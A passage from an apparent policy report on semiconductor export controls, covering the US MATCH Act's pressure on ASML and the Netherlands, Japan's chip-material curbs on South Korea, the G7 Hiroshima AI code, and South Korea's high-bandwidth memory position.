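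An ally that complied later could ask the agencies to lift the American controls, but the agencies would not have to agree. If they did lift the controls and the ally then weakened its own rules, they would have to restore the controls within 60 days of learning of the change.

The agencies could impose the controls by claiming jurisdiction over the foreign machines or by restricting the American components inside them. The first method combines the foreign direct product rule with a zero threshold for American content. It would also cover any machine containing a chip presumed to be made with American software or tools. Nearly all chips are made this way, so the rule would cover practically every modern machine. Former Biden officials had feared that allies would "design out" American parts, but an ally that wanted to do so would have to design out the chips as well.

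The second method is simpler. ASML's light sources come from San Diego, so the agencies could forbid their use in machines bound for China. ChinaTalk adds that a company that defied the controls could face fines, asset seizure, and the loss of American technology.

These provisions would require officials to use an option that Biden's officials declined, and would leave them at most 90 days of discretion. The April text expires five years after enactment, although ChinaTalk describes the controls as carved "into stone".

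### The American case for the bill

The main argument for the bill is that, four years after the American export controls of October 2022, the allies have only partly matched them. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service advanced factories in China, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron are. The American companies have a reasonable complaint, since servicing can bring in as much as 25 percent of a toolmaker's income, according to ChinaTalk.

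The gap also matters for security. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) says that China has imported hundreds of immersion machines from the Netherlands, which need constant servicing. A ban on new sales does not affect those machines. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips," and argued that it probably could not for years.

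In *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) judges that China's new immersion tools are not ready for production, but that allied and American servicing is speeding their development. He also argues that existing US rules allow a response. If so, the case for the bill rests more on the executive's reluctance to use its legal powers than on a lack of them. When ChinaTalk wrote its analysis, the US government had not substantially updated its controls on chipmaking tools since December 2024, and President Trump was negotiating with Beijing. Many in Congress wanted to prevent a deal from loosening those controls.

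How much a servicing ban would slow China is uncertain. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would stop working within a year. ChinaTalk doubts this because most of the engineers who maintain them in China are Chinese. If ASML and Tokyo Electron left, many could stay and do the same work for higher pay. Spare parts would be harder to find. The lasers in immersion machines wear out, and the usual suppliers are ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might replace these suppliers, and there is a busy market in unauthorised parts.

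Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level needed for advanced chips, so a ban could simply push Chinese factories to buy them. The bill would hurt China most in lithography, where it has no good substitute for foreign tools, but the Netherlands would bear nearly all the cost of that restriction.

ChinaTalk concludes that the bill is worth passing, though not a complete solution, if one regards a maximum lead over China as critical to national security. It is less concerned than many about the allies' reaction. They did not break with Washington over its threats to annex Greenland or leave NATO, so it considers them unlikely to do so over lithography machines.

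He does discuss one case in which they resisted. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan dropped the sanctions a few months later. The parallel is imperfect, as he notes. Europe wanted the gas for its own energy security, while ASML's sales to China matter mainly to ASML and its suppliers. And although the Dutch government could order ASML to keep servicing its machines in China, it could not order a factory in San Diego to supply the lasers.

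### From the committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the MATCH Act on 22 April 2026 by 36 votes to 8, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. The Senate version stayed in committee. Supporters tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, rather than seek a separate vote in each chamber.

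By mid-July, senators planned to include the MATCH Act and two other chip bills in a package of amendments to their version of the National Defense Authorization Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by Senator Jim Banks's office. The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips abroad. Senior members of both parties supported the three bills, notably the Republican Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren. Much of the tech industry opposed them, and the administration had not publicly taken a position. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

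The defence bill itself was delayed. Senate Democrats voted against opening debate in July because of the Iran war and the bill's cost, and the question carried over to the end of the year.

The Dutch government formally rejected the MATCH Act in mid-November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales in China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma then argued that the bill went too far and would put European industry at a disadvantage (Stan, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, 2026).

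Parliament supported him. In early December it wrote to Congress that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). The argument is serious because ASML pays for its research out of its sales, and American chip designers depend on the results.

The letter arrived at a bad moment. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Politico's report in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The next day the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's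 *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington for two days in the second week of December. "The Netherlands cannot accept this law coming into effect," he said. In November he had reported good progress in the talks, but Darroch writes that a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had since led to new calls to keep chip technology from China.

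### What changed in the text

In the most important reported change since April, negotiators replaced the outright ban on servicing restricted tools in China with a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission first, according to Faisal. The 150-day deadline for allies to align their rules remained.

This change may be smaller than it sounds. The April text also required a licence for servicing, but it amounted to a ban because it instructed the Commerce Department to refuse licences. If the final text drops that instruction, the department could allow routine maintenance and block the rest, much as the Dutch do now, or it could still refuse nearly everything. The result would depend on who ran the department and how talks with Beijing were going.

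The change also gives the Dutch only part of what they asked for. It would protect some of ASML's income, but ASML would need Washington's permission for work that The Hague now licenses. Sjoerdsma's public objection is mainly about who decides. "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy," he said. The softer version is no better on that point, and it resembles the arrangement that the Dutch spent most of a year undoing in 2024.

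The evidence for the change is also thin. Faisal's article appeared on a small technology site that relies partly on Bloomberg, and it came out before the final defence package did. Three days later Darroch still described the bill as barring ASML from servicing machines in China. It's unclear who obtained the change. ASML and the Dutch government both wanted it, but others may have wanted it too, to keep a bargaining chip for talks with China.

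The AI Overwatch Act changed too. Its ban on Blackwell sales shrank from two years to 18 months by July.

### What the bill would cost ASML

Estimates of the MATCH Act's effect on ASML vary because they measure different things. The most detailed is Bank of America's, reported in the market news summary *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?*, which assumes a complete end to immersion sales and to services in China. Earlier, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion of sales were at risk, and in early December JP Morgan cut its forecast for 2028.

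| Estimate | What it assumes | Effect on ASML |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | No immersion machines or services for China | Revenue down 14 to 15 percent, operating profit down 16 to 17 percent |
| IO+, October 2026 | No sales or servicing of chip machines in China | Up to $9 billion of sales |
| JP Morgan, December 2026 | Chinese demand for less advanced tools dries up | 2028 revenue forecast down 10 percent |

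Bank of America's estimate amounts to a loss of between €4.6 billion and €4.9 billion a year, based on ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. It does not account for machines that ASML might sell elsewhere if chip production moved out of China. The estimate covers both machines and servicing, so the loss would be smaller if Washington licensed most maintenance.

China's share of ASML's business is falling even without a new law. Bank of America's estimate corresponds to a Chinese share of about 29 percent for 2025, but Caixin Global and AlgeriaTech's *Beyond EUV* both give 33 percent, or about €10.8 billion. ASML has told investors to expect about 20 percent in 2026. If total revenue stayed the same, that would be €6.5 billion, a drop of more than €4 billion. Since ASML is growing, the actual drop is probably smaller. The Dutch still have less Chinese business to protect than they did in 2024,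 and each year of delay in Congress lowers the bill's cost to them.

### Nexperia and the price of Chinese retaliation

None of these estimates includes Chinese retaliation. The Dutch had experienced it a year earlier, in a dispute over a much less advanced company.

Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a Cold War law, the Goods Availability Act, which allowed him to block or reverse the company's decisions. He cited serious management failings and a risk that Nexperia's technology and production would leave Europe. Within days a court in Amsterdam suspended the company's Chinese chief executive.

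On 4 October China stopped exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages most of the company's chips. Carmakers had few approved substitutes. Honda halted production at a factory in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada, and European manufacturers warned of stoppages. Beijing began allowing shipments again in November, after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order.

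The Netherlands tried to control one company for seven weeks, and the effects reached factories on two other continents. The dispute ended largely because the two larger powers reached a deal. The United States had also helped start it. The day before Karremans acted, Washington extended its export restrictions to companies, including Nexperia, that were majority-owned by firms on its blacklist. It suspended that rule as part of the deal.

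Chinese officials could respond to the MATCH Act by singling out the Netherlands again, or by restricting rare earths for all countries. ChinaTalk suggests Beijing might react more mildly to Congress than to the president, since Trump could say he had no choice. The Dutch might make the same excuse, as they could in 2023. The excuse would be more convincing if they let Washington impose the controls than if they adopted them themselves, but then they would lose the licensing power they are trying to keep.

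### What the Dutch have gained so far

The Dutch still have ASML, as they did in 2023, and now have a clearer request. They want Congress to drop the bill, or at least to leave decisions about ASML to The Hague. By 7 December they had won at most a softer rule on servicing. Their publicly reported methods were letters, visits, appeals to partnership and membership of Pax Silica. They do not seem to have threatened to withhold anything, which is consistent with Dylan's finding that they could not win a cycle of retaliation.

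In 2025 the American company Nvidia lobbied to keep the GAIN AI Act, an earlier bill with similar restrictions on chip sales, out of the defence package, and it succeeded with the White House's support. By comparison, the Netherlands has so far obtained only a partial concession, which it may not have caused, although every leading chip designer depends on its monopoly.

Congress is also harder for an ally to bargain with than the officials of 2023, who cared about the relationship. Members of Congress answer to voters and American toolmakers, and few of them will have to negotiate with the Dutch government. The best remaining hope for the Dutch may be the executive branch, which would write the regulations, decide on the extension and, if the softer text becomes law, issue the servicing licences.

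## Japan's chip materials and toolmakers

The MATCH Act would put Tokyo Electron and other Japanese toolmakers on the same 150-day timetable as ASML. Japan's hold on the chip industry is spread more widely than the Netherlands', across groups of companies that lead markets for chemicals and tools. In 2019, Japan also restricted exports of chip inputs to South Korea on its own initiative, and the trade data from that dispute are the best available evidence of what happens when one middle power restricts another's supply. This account runs to early December 2026.

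### Photoresist, masks and coating machines

Kodak developed photoresist in the 1950s, and Japanese companies started later, with Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK) beginning work in 1962. Mizuho Bank attributes the Japanese makers' survival to better technology. TOK, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical now have about 90 percent of the market for the photoresist used in EUV machines, according to the Korean news site Digital Today. Japanese companies are similarly dominant in blank masks, the plates on which chipmakers draw the pattern for each layer.

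Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, leads the market for machines that spread photoresist on a wafer and develop it after exposure. It also competes with Lam Research in etching tools. ASML and Tokyo Electron together hold 30 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment, compared with 40 percent for the three largest American companies, according to Makioka and Zhang's *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (2024).

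Chip materials are cheap compared with what depends on them. The world market was $73.2 billion in 2025, according to the industry association SEMI. In 2018 South Korea bought only about $509 million worth of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide from Japan, according to Makioka and Zhang, while chips made up a fifth of South Korea's exports. In theory this gives Japan good leverage, because stopping the trade would cost Japan little and South Korea a great deal.

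Some of the production is leaving Japan, however. In September 2026, TOK marked the completion of a 101 billion won ($73 million) plant in Pyeongtaek, South Korea (Cheng, 2026, *TOK completes KRW101 billion facility in South Korea*). JSR is building another South Korean plant, due to open by the end of 2026, to make a newer metal-based resist for EUV, according to the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce. The Japanese government can refuse to license chemical exports, but it has much less control over what a Japanese company's subsidiary makes in Pyeongtaek.

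### Rapidus

Japan has the materials and tools but no factory making leading-edge chips. Rapidus, a company set up in 2022, is supposed to change that by making 2-nanometre chips at a plant in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido.

In April 2026 the government granted Rapidus another 631.5 billion yen, which brought state support since fiscal 2022 to as much as 2.454 trillion yen (about $15.6 billion), according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026). The government plans to reach 2.9 trillion yen by fiscal 2027, and TrendForce (2025) reported that it would tighten its control over the company as the funding grew. The government is also a shareholder, with 250 billion yen invested by June 2026.

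Private investors have been slower. More than 30 companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, contributed 167.6 billion yen to a funding round that Rapidus (2026) announced in March. Rapidus wants about 1 trillion yen in private equity and more than 2 trillion yen in other private finance, according to the commodities news service Argus Media.

Rapidus's engineering has gone better than its fundraising. Its prototype transistors meet their planned electrical characteristics, according to TechSpot's *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans*, and in April the company said its prototype packaging line was fully running. It planned to start making test chips to customers' designs by late 2026 and to begin mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028. TSMC began mass-producing its own 2-nanometre chips in late 2025. Rapidus's chief technology officer hopes to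 cut the gap with TSMC to around six months at the 1-nanometre generation, according to TrendForce (2026).

In Dylan's terms, Rapidus is a bid for autonomy. It would partly protect Japan if it lost access to Taiwan's factories, but a foundry gives its government leverage over others only when customers have no other supplier, and Rapidus has not yet sold a chip. Rapidus also needs EUV machines from ASML, which makes Japan more dependent on the Netherlands and, through the foreign direct product rule, on Washington.

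### Why Japan tightened exports to South Korea

In October and November 2018, South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan protested that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims.

On 1 July 2019 Japan's trade ministry, METI, announced stricter export procedures for three materials that South Korean chip and display makers needed: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; fluorinated polyimide, a plastic used mainly in displays; and photoresist. Until then an exporter could cover years of sales with a single bulk licence. From 4 July exporters had to apply separately for each contract, with details of the buyer and the product, and officials could refuse. In August Japan also took South Korea off its "white list" of trusted destinations.

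The ministry gave security as its reason. It cited "inappropriate incidents" in South Korea's handling of controlled goods and complained that the Korean authorities had not agreed to discuss them, according to a summary by CISTEC, a Japanese export-control association. The ministry described the change as the end of favourable treatment and denied that it was an embargo. "It is not a retaliatory measure," said Yasutoshi Nishimura, the deputy chief cabinet secretary, as quoted by Kageyama and Kim.

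His superior, Yoshihide Suga, weakened this defence the same week. He told reporters that trust had broken down because South Korea had not offered "satisfactory solutions" at the G20 summit in Osaka, according to the Associated Press (2019). Heads of government would not normally settle paperwork on hydrogen fluoride at a summit. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the curbs retaliation for the court rulings, and the timing makes that the more likely explanation, although METI may also have had real complaints.

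### What happened to the trade

Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell 83.7 percent by volume between June and July 2019, to 479 tons (The Japan Times, 2019). A single month can be misleading because buyers may have stocked up beforehand. Makioka and Zhang therefore tracked monthly trade from January 2018 to May 2021, comparing Japan's sales of the restricted materials to South Korea with its sales of similar products and its sales to other countries. To test whether chance could explain the result, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time assuming that Japan had restricted some other product or destination.

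One study estimates that Japan's export curbs cut hydrogen fluoride exports by 96.8 percent in the third quarter of 2019, and the trade was still well below normal in 2021. The exact size of the drop depends on the method, and an earlier version of the study put it at 87.9 percent.

Photoresist and polyimide exports barely changed. The curbs covered only some kinds of each, and for photoresist these were mainly the EUV types, which made up less than one percent of the customs category by quantity. In December 2019 Japan also resumed allowing three-year bulk licences for photoresist (Shilov 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*).

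| Japan's share of South Korean imports | July 2018 to June 2019 | July 2019 to June 2020 | July 2020 to May 2021 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 42.9% | 9.0% | 14.0% | Over 20% (2023) |
| Photoresist | 92.9% | 86.8% | 84.9% | 65.4% (2024) |

The figures up to 2021 come from Daum's *S. Korea's materials and components reliance on Japan declined across the board*. The later figures come from the Korean newspaper Asia Economy for hydrogen fluoride and the trade publication SemiMedia (2025) for photoresist. In Makioka and Zhang's data, Japan's starting share of hydrogen fluoride is lower, at 32 percent.

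### How South Korea replaced Japanese supplies

In August 2019 the South Korean government announced 7.8 trillion won (about $6 billion) in funding over seven years to make strategic materials at home. SoulBrain doubled its capacity for high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride and SK Materials learned to make hydrogen fluoride gas, according to the Korean newspaper ETNews. Dongjin Semichem developed photoresists.

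Buyers also turned to suppliers outside Japan, and imports of hydrogen fluoride from the United States and Taiwan jumped. For EUV photoresist, Samsung turned to a Belgian joint venture between the research centre IMEC and JSR, and the value of photoresist imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold in the first quarter of the curbs. JSR is Japanese, so Samsung still relied partly on a Japanese company, but METI's export licensing did not cover shipments from Belgium. Japanese companies also increased output at their plants in South Korea. Makioka and Zhang raise the possibility that some sent hydrogen fluoride there through the United States, since Japanese exports to the United States rose at the same time.

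China also gained. Its share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports rose from 52 percent in 2018 to 75 percent in 2020 and 78 percent in the first seven months of 2022, according to Li (2022). South Korea had become less dependent on Japan, a fellow American ally, by depending more on China, which neither Tokyo nor Washington can have wanted.

It is unclear how much Japan's curbs hurt South Korea's chip production. Makioka and Zhang found that South Korean imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands fell by 98.6 percent in the third quarter of 2019, and suggest that factories put off buying machines because they feared running short of chemicals. An earlier version of their paper put the fall at 54.7 percent. Demand for memory chips was also weak in late 2019, so it is hard to say how much of the fall Japan caused. Exports of finished chips dipped in the last quarter of the year,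 but Makioka and Zhang call that evidence inconclusive.

### What the curbs achieved

Japan never published a demand, so its success has to be judged against two possible aims. It could claim success on the one it admitted to. After three days of talks in March 2023, METI reported in *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) that South Korea had strengthened its export-control authority. The ministry restored bulk licences for the three materials on 23 March, and South Korea dropped its World Trade Organization complaint the same day. Japan put South Korea back on the white list in July.

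On wartime labour, Japan also got something close to what it wanted. Earlier in March the government of President Yoon Suk Yeol had proposed that a Korean foundation compensate the victims, so the Japanese companies would not have to. But this came nearly four years after the curbs began, from a new president who wanted better relations with Japan. If the curbs had forced the concession, it should have come in 2019 or 2020, when they hurt most. Instead, the Korean government at the time responded with a legal challenge and subsidies. By 2023 Korean chipmakers had other suppliers, and at most the curbs gave Japan something to offer in return.

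Japan's export curbs on South Korea hurt Japanese companies. Morita Chemical, which sent over 90 percent of its hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea, could not ship any there for six months. When the curbs ended, customers who had spent money on approving a new supplier had little reason to return, and by 2023 Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports was still only about half what it had been before the curbs.

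Japan's leverage depends more on how hard its suppliers are to replace than on their market share. When Japan curbed exports of chip materials to South Korea, South Korea replaced most of its Japanese hydrogen fluoride within months because other companies knew how to make it. It has spent longer trying to replace Japanese photoresist, but two-thirds of its photoresist imports still came from Japan in 2024. Japan relaxed the photoresist curbs after less than six months, so it never really tested a cut-off of the material on which it has the strongest hold.

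### The equipment controls of 2023

On 31 March 2023, eight days after restoring the Korean licences, Japan announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment for cleaning, deposition, annealing, lithography, etching and testing. The controls took effect on 23 July and affected about ten companies, including Tokyo Electron. Exports to about 160 destinations, including China, faced stricter procedures, while exports to 42 others, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, kept easier terms, according to Toh and Ogura in *Japan joins the US and Europe in chipmaking curbs on China*.

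Japan's controls followed months of American lobbying and the deal that Japan and the Netherlands made with Washington in January 2023. No public evidence suggests that Japan would have adopted them on its own. But there is less evidence than in ASML's case, because no one has published interviews with Japanese negotiators like those Dylan did with Dutch and American ones.

Japan chose to describe technologies in its export controls without naming China, which the American controls of October 2022 mentioned 20 times. Some officials in Tokyo worried that the combative American approach would provoke Beijing needlessly, according to Reuters' *As Japan aligns with U.S. chip curbs on China*. The Japanese controls were still substantial. The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* (2023) described the list as broader than expected. Japanese toolmakers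 also had more to lose than their American and Dutch rivals because, according to the Taiwanese newspaper DIGITIMES, they had larger market shares in China. The immediate damage was probably small, since Chinese chipmakers had bought a lot of equipment in advance.

Like the Netherlands, Japan kept its own licensing system and some discretion over individual sales, and the United States got controls it had asked for. If Japan asked for anything in return, the request is in the unpublished January deal.

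### How China has responded

China's commerce ministry said it "firmly opposes" the controls and called them an abuse, according to Deng's *Tech war*. In July 2023 Beijing announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips, but the requirement applied to buyers in all countries.

China's measures aimed specifically at Japan came later, in a dispute over Taiwan. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against the island. In January 2026 China restricted exports to Japan of goods with military uses without saying which goods, and experts expected them to include rare earths (Chavez, 2026, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*). In June it banned such exports to 20 Japanese organisations and put 20 more on a watch list, citing Japan's "re-militarization"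 (state-owned China Daily, 2026, *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities*). Trade data showed that shipments of several rare earths and rare metals, mainly those important for defence, had stopped (Japan Today, *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*).

China also put pressure on Japanese chip materials. In January 2026 it opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that factories use to lay thin films on chips. In September, with the investigation still running, it began making importers pay deposits of up to 99.2 percent, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). Japan is the leading producer of the purest grade. Chinese officials evidently either thought their chipmakers could tolerate a higher price or wanted Chinese suppliers to get the business.

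China justified these measures by citing Taiwan, rearmament and trade law, so they cannot simply be counted as a consequence of the 2023 controls. They do bear on whether Japan could withstand escalation. Japan's materials companies need minerals from China, which has also curbed exports of tungsten, a metal widely used in chip factories, as Ma (2026) points out in *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?* Japan responded to the dichlorosilane measure with a protest. In October the Financial Times reported that Japan had asked the United States to press China over a possible shortage of yttrium, a rare earth, and Beijing publicly defended its curbs, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026). Because Japan needs American help to get minerals, it is badly placed to threaten Washington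 with a shortage of photoresist.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan has influenced safety rules for AI developers more visibly through its 2023 chairmanship of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, than through chips. It used the Hiroshima summit in May to start talks on advanced AI, called the Hiroshima AI Process. In October, G7 leaders endorsed a voluntary code of conduct that asks developers to test their models for serious risks before and after release, publish what the models can and cannot do, protect them from theft, and help people recognise AI-generated content.

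Under Italy's chairmanship in 2024, the G7 asked the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries and launched it on 7 February 2025. Developers describe their practices in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers under the developers' names. It does not certify them, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes.

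Thirteen companies pledged at the launch to take part in the OECD's reporting framework, as listed in Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). Seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and six American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). Meta and xAI were not among them. The first round, in April 2025, drew reports from 19 organisations, and 24 had reported by late 2025, according to the Mexican university UDLAP. The OECD's September 2025 analysis included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so most of the leading American developers report. In June 2026 the OECD launched a revised questionnaire, invited companies to update their reports every year, and set 1 September as the deadline for its next review (OECD, 2026).

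Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), in a study for the Brookings Institution, called the scheme a significant advance and found that companies got some use out of documenting their own practices. That benefit is real but modest. A company that doesn't take part loses nothing except perhaps some reputation, and one that reports must still comply separately with any laws that apply to it.

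Japan's chip position does not seem to have played any part in the G7 code. Japan's equipment controls took effect while G7 officials were working on the code, which gave it a chance to link the two, but there is no record that it tried. Japan has belonged to the G7 since the group's first summit in 1975, decades before EUV lithography. Italy, which has nothing like Japan's hold on chip materials, obtained the monitoring scheme when it chaired the G7. The leading American developers had also made similar voluntary promises to the White House in July 2023, so signing up to the code committed them to little that was new.

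Chairing the G7 let Japan choose the subject and put its name on the resulting code, and another member with an interest in AI could probably have done the same as chair. South Korea has a much stronger position than Japan in the memory that AI accelerators need, but it is not a G7 member and had no vote on the code.

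## South Korea's memory chips

In 2026 South Korea's two big memory makers supplied most of a component that was scarce worldwide. A government should have the most bargaining power when its companies' products are scarce, but by 6 December Seoul had spent much of the year trying to limit American tariffs and keep its companies' factories in China supplied with American tools.

### Why AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory

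A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, the processor must read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, each pass through them reads 70 gigabytes. Twelve ordinary server memory modules together move about 600 gigabytes a second, so one pass would take over a tenth of a second. The eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory on an Nvidia B200 move about 8,000 gigabytes a second, so a pass would take less than a hundredth of a second. One pass can serve many users at once, but with slow memory the processor would still spend most of its time waiting for data.

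HBM is fast because it is wide. An ordinary module sends data over 64 connections, while an HBM stack has 1,024, or 2,048 in the newest generation, HBM4. A circuit board has no room for that many wires, so the memory has to sit within millimetres of the processor. Production takes several steps:

1. A memory factory makes chips of DRAM, the working memory in every computer. It etches thousands of tiny holes through each chip and fills them with copper, so that signals can travel vertically.
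2. It grinds the chips to a fraction of their original thickness.
3. It bonds eight, twelve or sixteen of them on top of a base chip that directs the traffic.
4. A packaging plant, usually TSMC's, mounts the stacks and the processor side by side on a slice of silicon that carries the wires between them.

Taller stacks are harder to make. If each layer has a 99 percent chance of bonding correctly, 89 percent of twelve-layer stacks work, but at 95 percent per layer only 54 percent do. Customers also test each maker's product at length before they buy. SK Hynix had trouble aligning HBM4's data signals in 2026, which delayed its customers' approval and pushed volume production into the third quarter, according to TrendForce figures that Kwon (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24.

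### The 2026 shortage

| Share of revenue | HBM, first quarter 2026 | HBM, second quarter 2026 | All DRAM, third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 58% | 50% | 28.7% |
| Samsung | 21% | 33% | 37.8% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | 20.6% |

The HBM shares are estimates from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*, and the second-quarter figures add up to 101 percent because of rounding. The DRAM shares are TrendForce's, as reported in Park (2026) and iNews24. The two Korean companies' combined HBM share of 83 percent is below the "roughly 90%" that Chanlett-Avery and Lee give. Samsung may have passed SK Hynix since. The investment bank Bernstein put Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion, but it estimated these figures from regional export statistics.

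By these estimates, HBM brought in only 12 to 14 percent of either company's DRAM revenue. The shortage has spread to ordinary memory, partly because HBM takes roughly three times as much factory capacity per bit, so making it displaces other chips. American cloud companies kept ordering server memory even after negotiating multi-year supply contracts. Total DRAM revenue rose 24.5 percent in the third quarter, to over $192 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). TrendForce expected prices, including those of HBM, to rise another 15 to 20 percent in the fourth quarter. The shortage also reached flash memory, which keeps data without power. Flash prices had been rising since late 2025 and did not fall until November, when TrendForce was forecasting that supply would exceed demand in 2027.

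Most of the benefit has gone to the companies. SK Hynix's quarterly revenue passed 100 trillion won ($75 billion) for the first time, with an operating margin of 80 percent, and the company had long-term agreements with 14 major customers (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business*).

South Korea's memory chips are a strong chokepoint for the next year or two, because Micron, the only American maker, could not quickly replace the two South Korean makers. Harold (2025), in the RAND paper *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States*, counts control over inputs to the AI supply chain among South Korea's assets. After Washington cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, there were calls for Seoul to use its place in chip production as leverage, according to Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic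 models highlights need for AI sovereignty*.

But to withhold memory, the government would have to make Samsung and SK Hynix break contracts with some of their best customers. Both companies use American tools at home as well as in China, and South Korea relies on the United States for its defence against the North. South Korea is therefore no better able than the Netherlands to withstand escalation, which is Dylan's third condition.

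### American controls on memory and factories

The United States had already restricted part of the HBM trade before the shortage. In December 2024 BIS began requiring licences to sell China HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" (a stack's bandwidth divided by its area) above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which covered every type then in production. The foreign direct product rule extended the control to stacks made in South Korea. Samsung had more to lose than SK Hynix, which sold most of its HBM to Nvidia and other American customers. Samsung was behind in that market and relied more on Chinese buyers.

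The same package of rules covered foreign chipmaking tools bound for certain Chinese factories. BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had adopted controls of their own, but not South Korea. By holding back from the American system, South Korea left its toolmakers subject to the rules.

The larger dispute concerns the Korean companies' plants in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash in Dalian. Washington at first waived its October 2022 controls for them. In 2023 the Commerce Department gave SK Hynix a broader form of "validated end-user" status, which let it bring in American tools indefinitely, according to Nam's *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026). In 2025 the department called such permissions a "Biden-era loophole" and revoked them, effective at the end of the year.

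On 30 December 2025, a day before the status lapsed, news came that Samsung and SK Hynix had annual licences for 2026 (The Star, *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*, 2025). These licences limit quantities and exclude tools for upgrading or expanding a plant. The companies can keep their factories running but must reapply every year. SK Hynix was still negotiating its 2027 licence in November 2026.

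The licences are the main thing South Korea won back. Neither government said they were part of an exchange, though they came six weeks after the two had published the terms of a trade deal. TSMC received a similar licence for its Nanjing factory at about the same time, before Taiwan had concluded its own trade deal. Washington therefore probably had its own reasons to keep foreign-owned plants in China running, and Seoul might have got the licences without a deal.

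### The New York factory

SK Hynix then tried a more explicit bargain. Its American subsidiary Solidigm, which makes flash memory, planned to spend about $45 billion on two plants in Marcy, New York, and possibly $100 billion over time. It made the investment conditional on permission to send more American tools to Dalian, where higher output would help pay for the New York plants.

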